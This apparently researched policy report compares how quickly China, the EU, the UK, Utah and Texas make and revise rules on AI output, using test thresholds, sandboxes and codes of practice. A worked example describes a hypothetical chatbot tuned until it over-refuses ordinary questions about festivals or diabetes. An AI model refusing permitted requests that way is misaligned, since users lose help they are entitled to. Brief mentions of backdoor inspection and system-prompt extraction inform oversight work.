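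The most important change was to judge providers on their effort instead of their results. A language model produces likely text and sometimes gets facts wrong, so no provider could have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true. The July text requires a provider to show that it took reasonable steps. Companies can meet that requirement, but officials decide which steps are enough.

Two of the deletions changed less than they seem to. The draft's real-name article only told providers to follow the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force. Removing the sentence on data sources did not free companies to train on pirated material. Seven months later, a technical document specified that they need a licence for open-source data, collection records for data they gather themselves, and a valid contract for data they buy. They may not train on material they find to infringe copyright.

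The CAC corrected an unworkable draft in three months. Few legislatures could do that, but the CAC made the correction before any company had spent money on complying.

### The tests behind the rules

The technical document came from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes TC260 as the CAC's technical standards group. TC260 published a draft of its tests in October 2023 and the final document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. By then the generative AI rules had been in force for 198 days, during which companies had to meet the legal duties without final pass marks. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

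The 2024 document and the 2025 standard use the same main numbers but give them different legal weight. In CSET's translation of the 2024 document, an item with the verb "should" is a recommendation, and failing it does not affect the overall result of the assessment. The 2025 standard, which CSET also translated, moves most of the test procedure into an appendix "for reference".

| Item | Number | Status in 2024 | Status in 2025 |
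|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of questions for testing output | At least 2,000 | Recommendation | Reference appendix |
| Refresh of that bank | At least monthly | Recommendation | Reference appendix |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% of 1,000 or more | Requirement | 90% required; sample size in reference appendix |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | Requirement | Reference appendix |
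| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At most 5% of 300 or more | Requirement | Reference appendix |

Under the 2024 document, a company with 1,500 questions, updated every three months, could still have reported full compliance if the questions covered all 31 risks and the company could justify that schedule as timely. Even so, most companies probably treat the 2025 appendix as compulsory.

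#### A worked example

Suppose a start-up wants to file a chatbot under the 2024 document, which requires at least 90 per cent of answers to be safe under each of three methods. It puts a different set of 1,000 questions from its bank to the chatbot for each method. Human reviewers find one of the 31 risks in 84 answers, so 91.6 per cent are safe. A keyword filter flags 61, so 93.9 per cent are safe. A classification model (a program that sorts answers into risk categories) flags 112, so only 88.8 per cent are safe and the chatbot fails.

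The start-up makes its chatbot more cautious and tests it again. The classification model now flags only 70 of 1,000 answers, and the chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it now also refuses 21 of 300 ordinary questions, about such things as Chinese festivals or the symptoms of diabetes, and the limit is 15. The start-up has to retrain it. The chatbot passes when it refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse and 12 of the ordinary ones, as long as more than 90 per cent of its answers are still safe.

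Failing an item does not automatically keep a product off the market. The company marks the item "does not conform" in its report and explains why. It can offer proof that another method makes the chatbot equally safe, or describe how it will fix the problem. The overall result is then "partially met". The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment sign the report. TC260's document has no rule on whether officials should accept a partial result, so the CAC decides.

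#### What the pass mark misses

The 90 per cent threshold does not distinguish between risks. At least 50 questions should cover each of the 17 risks in the groups on political and other banned content and on discrimination, and at least 20 should cover each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. "Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" is in the group with the lower minimum. If a company writes only 20 questions on it, about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. Dangerous answers to all ten would lower a chatbot's score by one percentage point.

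The stricter refusal test does not close this gap. Its questions must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, which include subversion, obscenity and ethnic discrimination but not harm to a person's health. Providers may add questions on self-harm but are not required to. The strictest thresholds therefore apply to the risks that most concern the state.

The company also writes the questions. Both documents specify how many there are and what they cover, but neither sets a level of difficulty. A chatbot that scores 95 per cent on easy questions may be less safe than one that scores 89 per cent on questions designed to trip it up. Officials who review many filings may learn to spot an easy test, but they cannot do so from the score alone.

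### Has China revised any of these rules quickly?

China has not replaced any of the four regulations, so none has a revision interval yet. Digital Policy Alert lists the algorithm rules as in force, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) lists the deep synthesis rules as valid. By December 2026, the algorithm rules had gone unrevised for four years and nine months, the deep synthesis rules for almost four years, the generative AI rules for more than three years, and the labelling rules for fifteen months.

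The labelling regulation is the closest thing to a revision. The deep synthesis rules had required providers to put visible labels on certain kinds of synthetic content since January 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specify how. There are now two kinds of label, one visible to users and one hidden in the file's data, as Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) explains. Providers must add hidden labels to generated content in general, but visible ones only where the deep synthesis rules already required them. The more detailed duty took effect 965 days after the original one and left the older text in place, so companies must read both together.

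Technical standards changed faster. Some of the changes in the 2025 national standard reflect new technology or new concerns. The drafters added a section on models that run on a user's own device and told providers to inspect their models regularly for hidden backdoors. They dropped a clause on whether the chip supply was secure. The 611-day gap between TC260-003 and its successor's entry into force is still long for rules on products that change every few months.

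Enforcement has probably changed fastest, although nobody can date the changes exactly. Sheehan writes that officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. After years of designing tests and reviewing results, they understand it much better, and enforcement has become "far more streamlined and reasonable". Singer and Sheehan also see a three-year trend towards simpler compliance, which they attribute to the government's wish to keep Chinese AI competitive.

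Leaving the old regulations in place may be sensible, since a general rule does not need rewriting if the standards under it can change. But keeping them is not evidence that centralized regulators revise their rules sooner.

### "Small, fast, flexible" and the cost of vagueness

Chinese officials describe their method as *xiao, kuai, ling*, which Sheehan translates as "small, fast, flexible" and Zhang as "small, fast and targeted". The CAC's legal bureau used the phrase again on 3 June 2026 in an official explanation of the new rules on human-like AI, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026).

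Sheehan describes a method with three parts. The government issues narrow rules on particular problems instead of one comprehensive law. Each regulation reuses and refines tools from earlier ones, as the generative AI rules did with algorithm filing. Officials leave much of the detail to technical standards, which companies and researchers help write. Sheehan argues that this method is partly why China could impose heavy requirements and still largely catch up with American AI companies. He gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power, and does not claim that regulation caused the catch-up.

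However, a government can publish a rule quickly by leaving the hard questions for companies to answer. Singer and Sheehan warn that combining regulations and standards badly could produce vague rules with overly prescriptive compliance demands. China's generative AI rules came close to this at first. A company launching a chatbot in autumn 2023 knew it had to uphold socialist values and take "effective measures", but did not know what score would satisfy the CAC.

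Large companies can handle this uncertainty more easily than small ones. Those that helped to draft the 2024 document knew much about the tests before they were final, while start-ups outside the committee had to guess or wait. China's success with AI does not show that the uncertainty was harmless, because the companies that gave up on chatbots in 2023 are not counted among the successes.

The government seems to have recognised the problem. It published drafts of the labelling rules and the accompanying technical standard on the same day. The final standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the regulation and, unlike GB/T 45654, is mandatory. In an official commentary that Singer and Sheehan quote, Zhang welcomed it as a move from principles to "a new stage of refined regulation".

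Companies knew what the labels had to look like before the duty began, but this regulation was also the slowest of the four. It took effect 352 days after its draft, compared with 126 days for the generative AI regulation. However, companies did not have a final text to test themselves against for generative AI until the end of February 2024, 324 days after the first draft. Most of the apparent difference in speed comes from when the government chose to publish the detail.

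Officials also appear to have relaxed the filing process without announcing it. An established company may hear of such a change at its next meeting with the CAC, but a newcomer won't find it in the 2023 regulation, whose text has not changed.

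## Regulatory sandboxes

Chinese officials seem to have eased their filing requirements for chatbots without changing any published text. Democratic regulators can also ease a rule for particular companies, but they usually do so through a formal *regulatory sandbox*, in which chosen firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or clarified rules. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened the first one in 2016. By 2022, 57 countries had sandboxes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Several governments have since set up or proposed sandboxes for AI.

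### How a sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the process that many later schemes copied:

1. *Application.* A firm shows that its product is new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox and is ready to test.
2. *Agreed limits.* A case officer at the FCA helps the firm design the test. The FCA usually grants a restricted authorisation, which is a licence that caps how much business the firm may do. It can also waive a rule, give individual guidance or promise not to take enforcement action. The firm must have an exit plan, so that it can stop at any point with little harm to its customers.
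3. *Supervision.* The firm sells to real customers, typically for six months, and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. *Exit.* The firm writes a final report. It then applies for a full licence, changes its product or gives up.

In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran a test. Some of the tests raised problems similar to those in regulating chatbots. Several firms wanted to offer automated financial advice, and the FCA mostly required a qualified adviser to check the software's output. In one test, customers received their report at once, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. In another, an adviser sat with the customer and corrected the recommendations, and the firm could use the corrections to improve its algorithm.

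A Chinese pilot applies a new policy to everyone in the places selected, including companies that dislike it, whereas a sandbox admits only firms that have asked to join. A pilot also tries out a new rule, while a sandbox mostly relaxes an existing one, so it tests the product more than the policy. The FCA also adds some requirements. For example, it made a firm that guaranteed to sell customers' homes within 90 days hold extra capital. But it devised such safeguards for one firm at a time, which gives little idea of how they would work across an industry.

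A sandbox also avoids the difficulty of confining a chatbot test to one city, since a company can simply cap the number of users.

### What the UK evidence measures

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. It follows firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups, and the main sample was the 56 start-ups left after the economists removed large companies and firms with missing data.

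Start-ups that win a place in a sandbox are probably better than average, so comparing them with ordinary start-ups would exaggerate the benefit. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA admitted later. Their basic equation was

y = β × (1 if the firm has entered, 0 if not) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

where y is the logarithm of one plus the money a firm raised in a quarter. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, the quarter effect removes changes that hit all of them at once, and β is what remains for the sandbox to explain.

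Entering the FCA's sandbox raised a firm's funding by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 per cent. A second comparison, of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result (15.1 per cent). Funding had not been rising faster among firms that were about to enter, which makes it less likely that the FCA simply chose firms just as they were about to raise more money. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

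Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox worked partly by certifying firms' quality to investors, since younger and smaller firms, about which investors know least, gained most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice mattered too. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the *Review of Finance*, also reports higher survival rates and more patents. Hellmann and colleagues found benefits beyond the participants.

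These are good results for an industrial policy, but Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability. Critics they cite worried that regulators would become gatekeepers or that admitted start-ups would gain an unfair advantage.

#### Did the FCA rewrite any rules?

Cornelli and colleagues list faster rule changes among the possible benefits of a sandbox, since regulators see new products early, but they measured only what happened to firms. The FCA's review of its own innovation programme, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), also has little on the speed of rule changes. It reports that the groups of firms the FCA supported obtained authorisation about 40 per cent faster than usual, but the FCA conceded that it could not know how these firms would have done without its help.

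In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) sandbox, the closest example to a rule change concerns cryptocurrencies. Of the 135 products accepted for testing, 52 used distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA wrote that work with these firms "informed" its guidance on which cryptoassets it regulates. It published a draft of that guidance in January 2019, 26 months after admitting the first group. Such guidance explains what existing rules cover but does not replace them.

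In its sandbox, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool, so in practice the sandbox mainly helped firms get licensed faster. That doesn't mean the FCA wrote or revised its rules any sooner.

### AI sandboxes in late 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Spanish scheme had hosted 12 systems.

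EU legislators have since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as part of a wider postponement of duties under the Act. The amending law also lets the European Commission's AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission originally proposed opening it in 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

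The 12 systems in Spain's sandbox were "high-risk", the EU AI Act's category for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Tests of such systems may teach officials a lot about bias or record-keeping, but they are unlikely to show how a chatbot should respond to a lonely teenager.

#### The United Kingdom

The British government has proposed an AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox in which companies could use AI products under supervision while regulators relax particular rules. It asked for evidence from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. In an answer of 5 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described what the Lab "would" do.

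The proposal addresses the problem that the FCA left open. According to techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, the government asked how it could make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation (regulations under an enabling power), with "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny". If Parliament agreed, a minister could turn a successful test into a general rule without a new act.

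That requires Parliament to grant the power first. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026, promising controlled tests followed by "swift rollout of reforms". The government's main examples for the Lab are planning, clinical care and robotics, where existing rules may slow the use of AI. Because the aim is to remove obstacles, even a successful Lab might mostly speed up the loosening of rules.

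#### Texas

Texas has had a sandbox law since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), the Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration, and can extend the test for good cause. During the test, the state may not punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The company reports every quarter on how its system performs, how it reduces risks and what users think of it. Each year the department must send legislators a report that includes recommendations for changing the law.

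The waivers do not cover the Texas act's core prohibitions. These include bans on intentionally developing or deploying AI to incite harmful or criminal acts (Davis Polk, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025). The sandbox therefore cannot test the rule that comes closest to limiting what a chatbot may say.

The department must consult a new AI council on the scheme, but its director told the board in 2026 that council appointments were still pending, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in the title belong to a separate sandbox for the state's own use of AI.

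#### China

China has begun to add sandboxes to its own system. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services call for "AI sandbox security service platforms", and Fan Kefeng of the national standards institute has urged providers to use them for testing and evaluation, Economic Information Daily reports. Here the nationwide rules came first, so companies will test their products against rules that already bind them. Officials could use the results to revise the measures, which are labelled "interim".

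### Utah's mental-health chatbot law

Utah has the best example of an AI office that runs a sandbox and has contributed to a new rule on AI behaviour. In 2024 the state passed an AI Policy Act that created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can sign agreements that relax or clarify rules for a company while the company tests a product. It must also choose topics to study and, by 30 November each year, report to a legislative committee and recommend any laws it thinks are needed.

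The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose mental health as its first topic. Utahns were already using chatbots for emotional support, but the chatbots were not licensed therapists and were not covered by the rules on therapy. No rule required a chatbot to disclose that it was a machine or restricted how its maker used what people confided to it, according to the office's *Policy Work*.

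| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The AI office opens and begins to study mental-health chatbots |
| November 2024 | The study is under way |
| 10 February 2025 | A legislator introduces House Bill 452 |
| 25 March 2025 | The bill becomes law |
| 7 May 2025 | The law takes effect |

The office consulted clinicians, technologists, academics, parents of affected children, and people with mental illness, including some living in care facilities. Clinicians tended to stress the possible harms, while people with experience of mental illness often valued the access and independence that chatbots gave them. In Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, Zachary Boyd, the office's director, recalls that patients described their interests very differently from how their caregivers did. This account comes from the people who ran the review, but it helps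 to explain the compromise that followed.

The law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, bans the sale of identifiable health data and restricts advertising. Companies gain some legal protection against accusations of wrongdoing if they adopt safety measures, including testing before launch, a procedure for users in crisis, the involvement of clinicians and continued monitoring. Companies can decline the protection and skip the measures, so *Governing AI for Mental Health*, a 2026 critique, concludes that the clinical safeguards are essentially voluntary. It adds that the law does not regulate the content of conversations or define meaningful clinical involvement. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

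Utah's House Bill 452 took effect 86 days after its introduction. China's fastest AI regulation, on generative AI, took 126 days from public draft to entry into force. The comparison somewhat favours Utah because its law requires much less of companies, and officials in both places had started work before they published a text. Utah's example still shows that a legislature can act within three months when someone has done the preparation.

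The office attributes its contribution to the law to research and consultation, not to the results of a company's live test in the sandbox. It also wanted to regulate from the start. In the month the office opened, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that the office expected a draft bill by the end of the year. The study probably influenced what the law required more than whether Utah passed one.

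The office repeated the process in 2025, when it studied how to prove where images and recordings come from. Its findings contributed to House Bill 276 of 2026, which protects people against non-consensual deepfakes and sets requirements for tracing content. The process took about a year from study to law. The office's topics for 2026 are healthcare, liability and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

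Utah has also revised a rule quickly. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) records that in March 2025, about a year after passing the AI Policy Act, the state narrowed the Act's requirement to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. The original Act also had an expiry date, so legislators had to decide whether to keep the Act, and they extended the date at the same time. China's "interim" rules on generative AI have no expiry date.

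### Can a sandbox speed up rules on behaviour?

A sandbox works best when a company cannot launch without permission, because the regulator can then offer permission in return for supervision. Banks and therapists need licences, but in Britain and the United States a general-purpose chatbot usually does not, so its provider has little reason to accept a case officer and a limit on users. A start-up offering AI therapy might apply, but the large companies whose chatbots reach most people would have less to gain.

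The firms that do apply are also unlikely to be typical. A company that profits from keeping users in long conversations has little reason to volunteer for official scrutiny. Regulators then choose among the applicants, and the FCA had accepted only 27 per cent by the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*. Chinese ministries tend to pick favourable places for their pilots, and a sandbox can unintentionally produce the same bias.

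Small tests can also miss rare harms altogether. Suppose that a chatbot contributes to a serious crisis for one user in 10,000 over six months. The chance that a test with 1,000 users includes at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or under 10 per cent. A regulator would need about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and a single case would not show that the chatbot was to blame. If the company then launched the product to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them would be harmed. Other harms take longer than a test lasts. Someone may become dependent on a companion over a year, and teenagers may see less of one another once most of a school uses chatbots, which no test on a few scattered users would reveal.

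Sandboxes are more useful for questions about common behaviour. In one of the FCA's early tests, some of a bank's customers tried a savings product and saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. A chatbot regulator could use the same design to compare a break reminder after two hours, a reminder after three hours and no reminder. Six months would probably be enough to learn whether reminders shorten conversations, and officials could then use the results to revise the interval. Texas requires sandbox participants to report on performance and users' reactions, but its statute does not require a comparison group.

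## Codes of practice in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A code of practice spells out a legal duty for a whole industry, unlike a regulatory sandbox, which covers a few volunteers. The European Union published a code for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 and one on labelling AI-made content in June 2026. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes for social media platforms and search engines, and in 2026 it amended one that was 18 months old. China has not yet replaced any of its four regulations on AI output, so they have no revision interval to compare with Ofcom's.

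### Why a code can move faster than a statute

Fewer people have to agree on a code than on a statute. In the EU, independent experts write the code, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decide whether it is adequate. The European Parliament does not vote on it. In the UK, Ofcom writes the code, which takes effect unless either House of Parliament objects within 40 days, whereas a bill needs votes in favour.

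A code cannot extend beyond its statute. The EU code creates no legal duties of its own, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The British codes are made under the Online Safety Act 2023, whose main duties cover search engines and services where users can come across what others have posted. A chatbot that talks only to the person using it fits that description poorly, and Ofcom cannot extend the Act by rewriting a code.

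### What a code binds a company to

In the EU, companies choose whether to sign the code, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the consequences. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office will mainly check whether it follows the code. A signatory may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers. A company that does not sign must show its compliance in other ways, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

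In the UK, nobody signs. Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, applies each code to every service in its scope. A company that takes the recommended measures counts in law as having met the duty. A company may use other measures, and departing from the code does not by itself make it liable. But courts and Ofcom must take the code into account, and the company must keep a record of what it did instead. If Ofcom finds that it breached the underlying duty, the penalty can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. (Australia goes further and makes its industry codes directly enforceable.)

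The British code gives companies firmer protection than the European one, which offers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but no guarantee. Gaps in a British code are therefore more serious, because a platform that follows a weak code has still met its duty.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

#### Drafting

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It gave providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, one year to prepare for new duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). It left most of the detail of these duties to a code of practice.

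The AI Office invited participants to help draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended an online meeting on 30 September. Participants joined four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and governing it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, publishing drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They received 354 written submissions after the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

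The Commission planned to publish the final code in May 2025 but published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate. A large company could hardly adopt all the measures in three weeks, so the AI Office said it would treat signatories that needed more time as acting in good faith.

#### Behaviour and process

The final code has twelve commitments in three chapters. Most of them govern how a company organises and documents its work.

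| Subject | What the provider does | Does it govern what the model says or does? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documents the model on a standard form | No |
| Copyright | Adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Barely |
| Security | Takes cybersecurity measures | No |
| Responsibility | Assigns and funds roles for overseeing and managing risk | No |
| Serious incidents | Reports them | No |
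| Systemic risks | Assesses and reduces four named risks | Indirectly |
| Model specification | Describes how it intends the model to behave | The provider decides the behaviour |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Providers may well reduce these risks by training models to refuse certain requests, but they choose the method.

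The model specification comes closest to a rule on behaviour. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says the provider must state which principles the model should follow, which topics it should refuse, and how it should rank competing instructions, such as a user's request and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service). GovAI also proposes ways to judge whether the provider has been honest in its specification, such as having officials compare it with system prompts that outsiders have extracted from the product.

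China's test documents set a refusal rate, while the EU code only asks a provider to write down what its model will refuse. The European approach suits a product that changes every few months, because the company can update its description without waiting for officials. It also keeps the government out of decisions about which opinions a chatbot may express. But it gives little protection to a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. The four risks in the code do not include harm to a single user's mental health, and the code has nothing like California's break reminder. The EU wrote the code fairly quickly, but it contains almost no behavioural rules.

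#### Signatories

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the main Chinese developers, are not on the list either, but the Act still binds them.

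#### Enforcement and review

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. EU legislators postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

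The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision had been very cooperative until then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the slow pace of enforcement and of the resources behind it.

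The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. By December 2026 the text had not changed in almost 17 months, but guidance on interpreting it has come sooner. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of the commitment on responsibility, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with priorities for companies and a checklist. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Chinese officials similarly adjust how they apply rules without rewriting them, but the Commission publishes at least some of its interpretation, so newcomers can find it.

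Whenever the code changes, signatories decide whether to sign the new version. This could slow revisions or weaken them, because companies might decline to sign if the AI Office made the code much stricter.

### The EU's labelling code

The second European code concerns content that AI has made or altered. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to such content, and requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. Chatbots must also tell people that they are AI. Because users can see whether a company obeys these duties, the duties are much closer to behavioural rules than most of the general-purpose AI code is.

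Independent experts also drew up this code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and the Article 50 duties it covers took effect on 2 August. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50 (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

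China's labelling duty took effect eleven months before the European one. Chinese companies also had more time with the final text, 178 days compared with 53 in Europe, although the European duty itself had been in the Act since 2024.

### How Ofcom makes and amends a code

The Online Safety Act sets out the procedure in unusual detail:

1. *Consultation.* Ofcom drafts the code and must consult the minister, companies, and people who represent users, children and victims of harm. It must also consult experts in human rights, health and new technology, and several public commissioners.
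2. *Minister.* Ofcom sends the draft to the minister, who must put it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The minister can first order changes on limited grounds such as national security or public health, but cannot make Ofcom recommend a particular measure. After most such orders, both Houses must vote in favour.
3. *Parliament.* If the minister ordered no changes, either House can reject the draft within 40 days. The clock stops whenever both Houses adjourn for more than four days.
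4. *Issue.* Ofcom issues the code, which comes into force 21 days later.

Amendments follow the same route, except that Ofcom can skip the consultation and Parliament if it considers a change minor and the minister agrees. Such a change could be in force three weeks after Ofcom issues it, faster than any step China has taken on its AI regulations. Ofcom can also withdraw a code, and must then publish a notice.

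#### The first codes

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023 and gave Ofcom 18 months to submit its first main codes. Ofcom opened its consultation on illegal content on 9 November 2023. It received 353 responses to this and two related consultations, and published its final codes on 16 December 2024 with an explanation of more than 1,000 pages, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2024). The codes came into force on 17 March 2025, 494 days after the consultation opened. By the same measure, the codes on protecting children took 443 days, from 8 May 2024 to 25 July 2025.

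In Britain, a delay to a code also delays the legal duties it covers. Most of the safety duties in the Online Safety Act bind companies only once the first code on them is in force, so the duties to tackle illegal content took effect nearly 17 months after the Act became law.

#### The intimate images amendment

Ofcom's first codes recommended *hash matching* for images of child sexual abuse. A platform turns a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against it. The codes did not recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent.

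Ofcom proposed adding the measure on 30 June 2025, in a consultation on a large package of extra measures. Most of the about 50 respondents who commented supported it, but some worried that databases might contain unchecked fingerprints, which would lead platforms to block lawful pictures. In February 2026 the prime minister promised quick action on such images. On 18 February Ofcom announced that it would separate the measure from the package and decide on it early, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications accelerates timeline for proactive technology requirement* (2026). Ofcom published its decision on 18 May, and the government laid the amendment before Parliament on 1 June. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) described an amendment as the only way to make the change.

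The new measure came into force on 30 September 2026, 457 days after the consultation opened. The revision interval, measured from when the original code took effect, was 562 days. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about nine flagship models in that time.

Parliament's 40 days and the final 21 days make up only 61 of the 121 days between 1 June and 30 September. Ofcom had warned that the summer recess would delay a similar amendment on how platforms respond to crises, and the Act sets no deadline for issuing a code after the 40 days end.

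Ofcom moved quickly once it could enforce the measure. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were installing the technology, and others had blocked British users.

The rest of the package was slower. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, announced on 16 November that one new code and amendments to four others had gone to Parliament, 504 days after the consultation opened. The Christmas recess will pause the parliamentary review period, so the measures are unlikely to take effect before late January 2027. By splitting off the intimate images measure, Ofcom brought it in at least three months sooner.

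The amendment covers explicit deepfakes as well as photographs, but it applies to the platforms where images circulate, not to the AI systems that produce the deepfakes. Ofcom's record is therefore good evidence of how fast a democratic regulator can revise detailed rules, but weaker evidence about rules for chatbots.

### Drafting and revision compared

| Code | First public draft | Final text | In effect | Days, draft to final | Days, draft to effect |
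|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code | 14 November 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 238 | 261 |
| UK illegal content codes | 9 November 2023 | 16 December 2024 | 17 March 2025 | 403 | 494 |
| UK intimate images amendment | 30 June 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 322 | 457 |

The EU took 261 days from the first draft of its code of practice to the start of the duties, almost the same as the 253-day average for China's four AI regulations. The figures are close partly because the count leaves out the three years the EU needed to adopt the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before anyone could write the code. Chinese ministries relied on existing statutes. The EU figure rises to 626 days if the count runs until the Commission could enforce the duties.

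Ofcom was slower to write a first code but has already revised one, while the EU has not. The British interval of 562 days is a little shorter than the 611 days between China's 2024 chatbot tests and the national standard that succeeded them. However, the amendment took nearly as long as the original codes, though it added only one measure, which used existing technology, and the prime minister wanted it. Consultation and the decisions that followed took 322 of the 457 days, far more than Parliament took. Speeding up the procedure in Parliament would therefore have saved much less time than speeding up Ofcom's decision.

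The three governments also differ in who bears the burden when a text is late. In China, companies had to comply with the generative AI rules before the tests were final. In the UK, Ofcom published its final codes 91 days before the duties they explained took effect, while the public waited for protection. The EU set the start date in the Act and finished its code 23 days before it.

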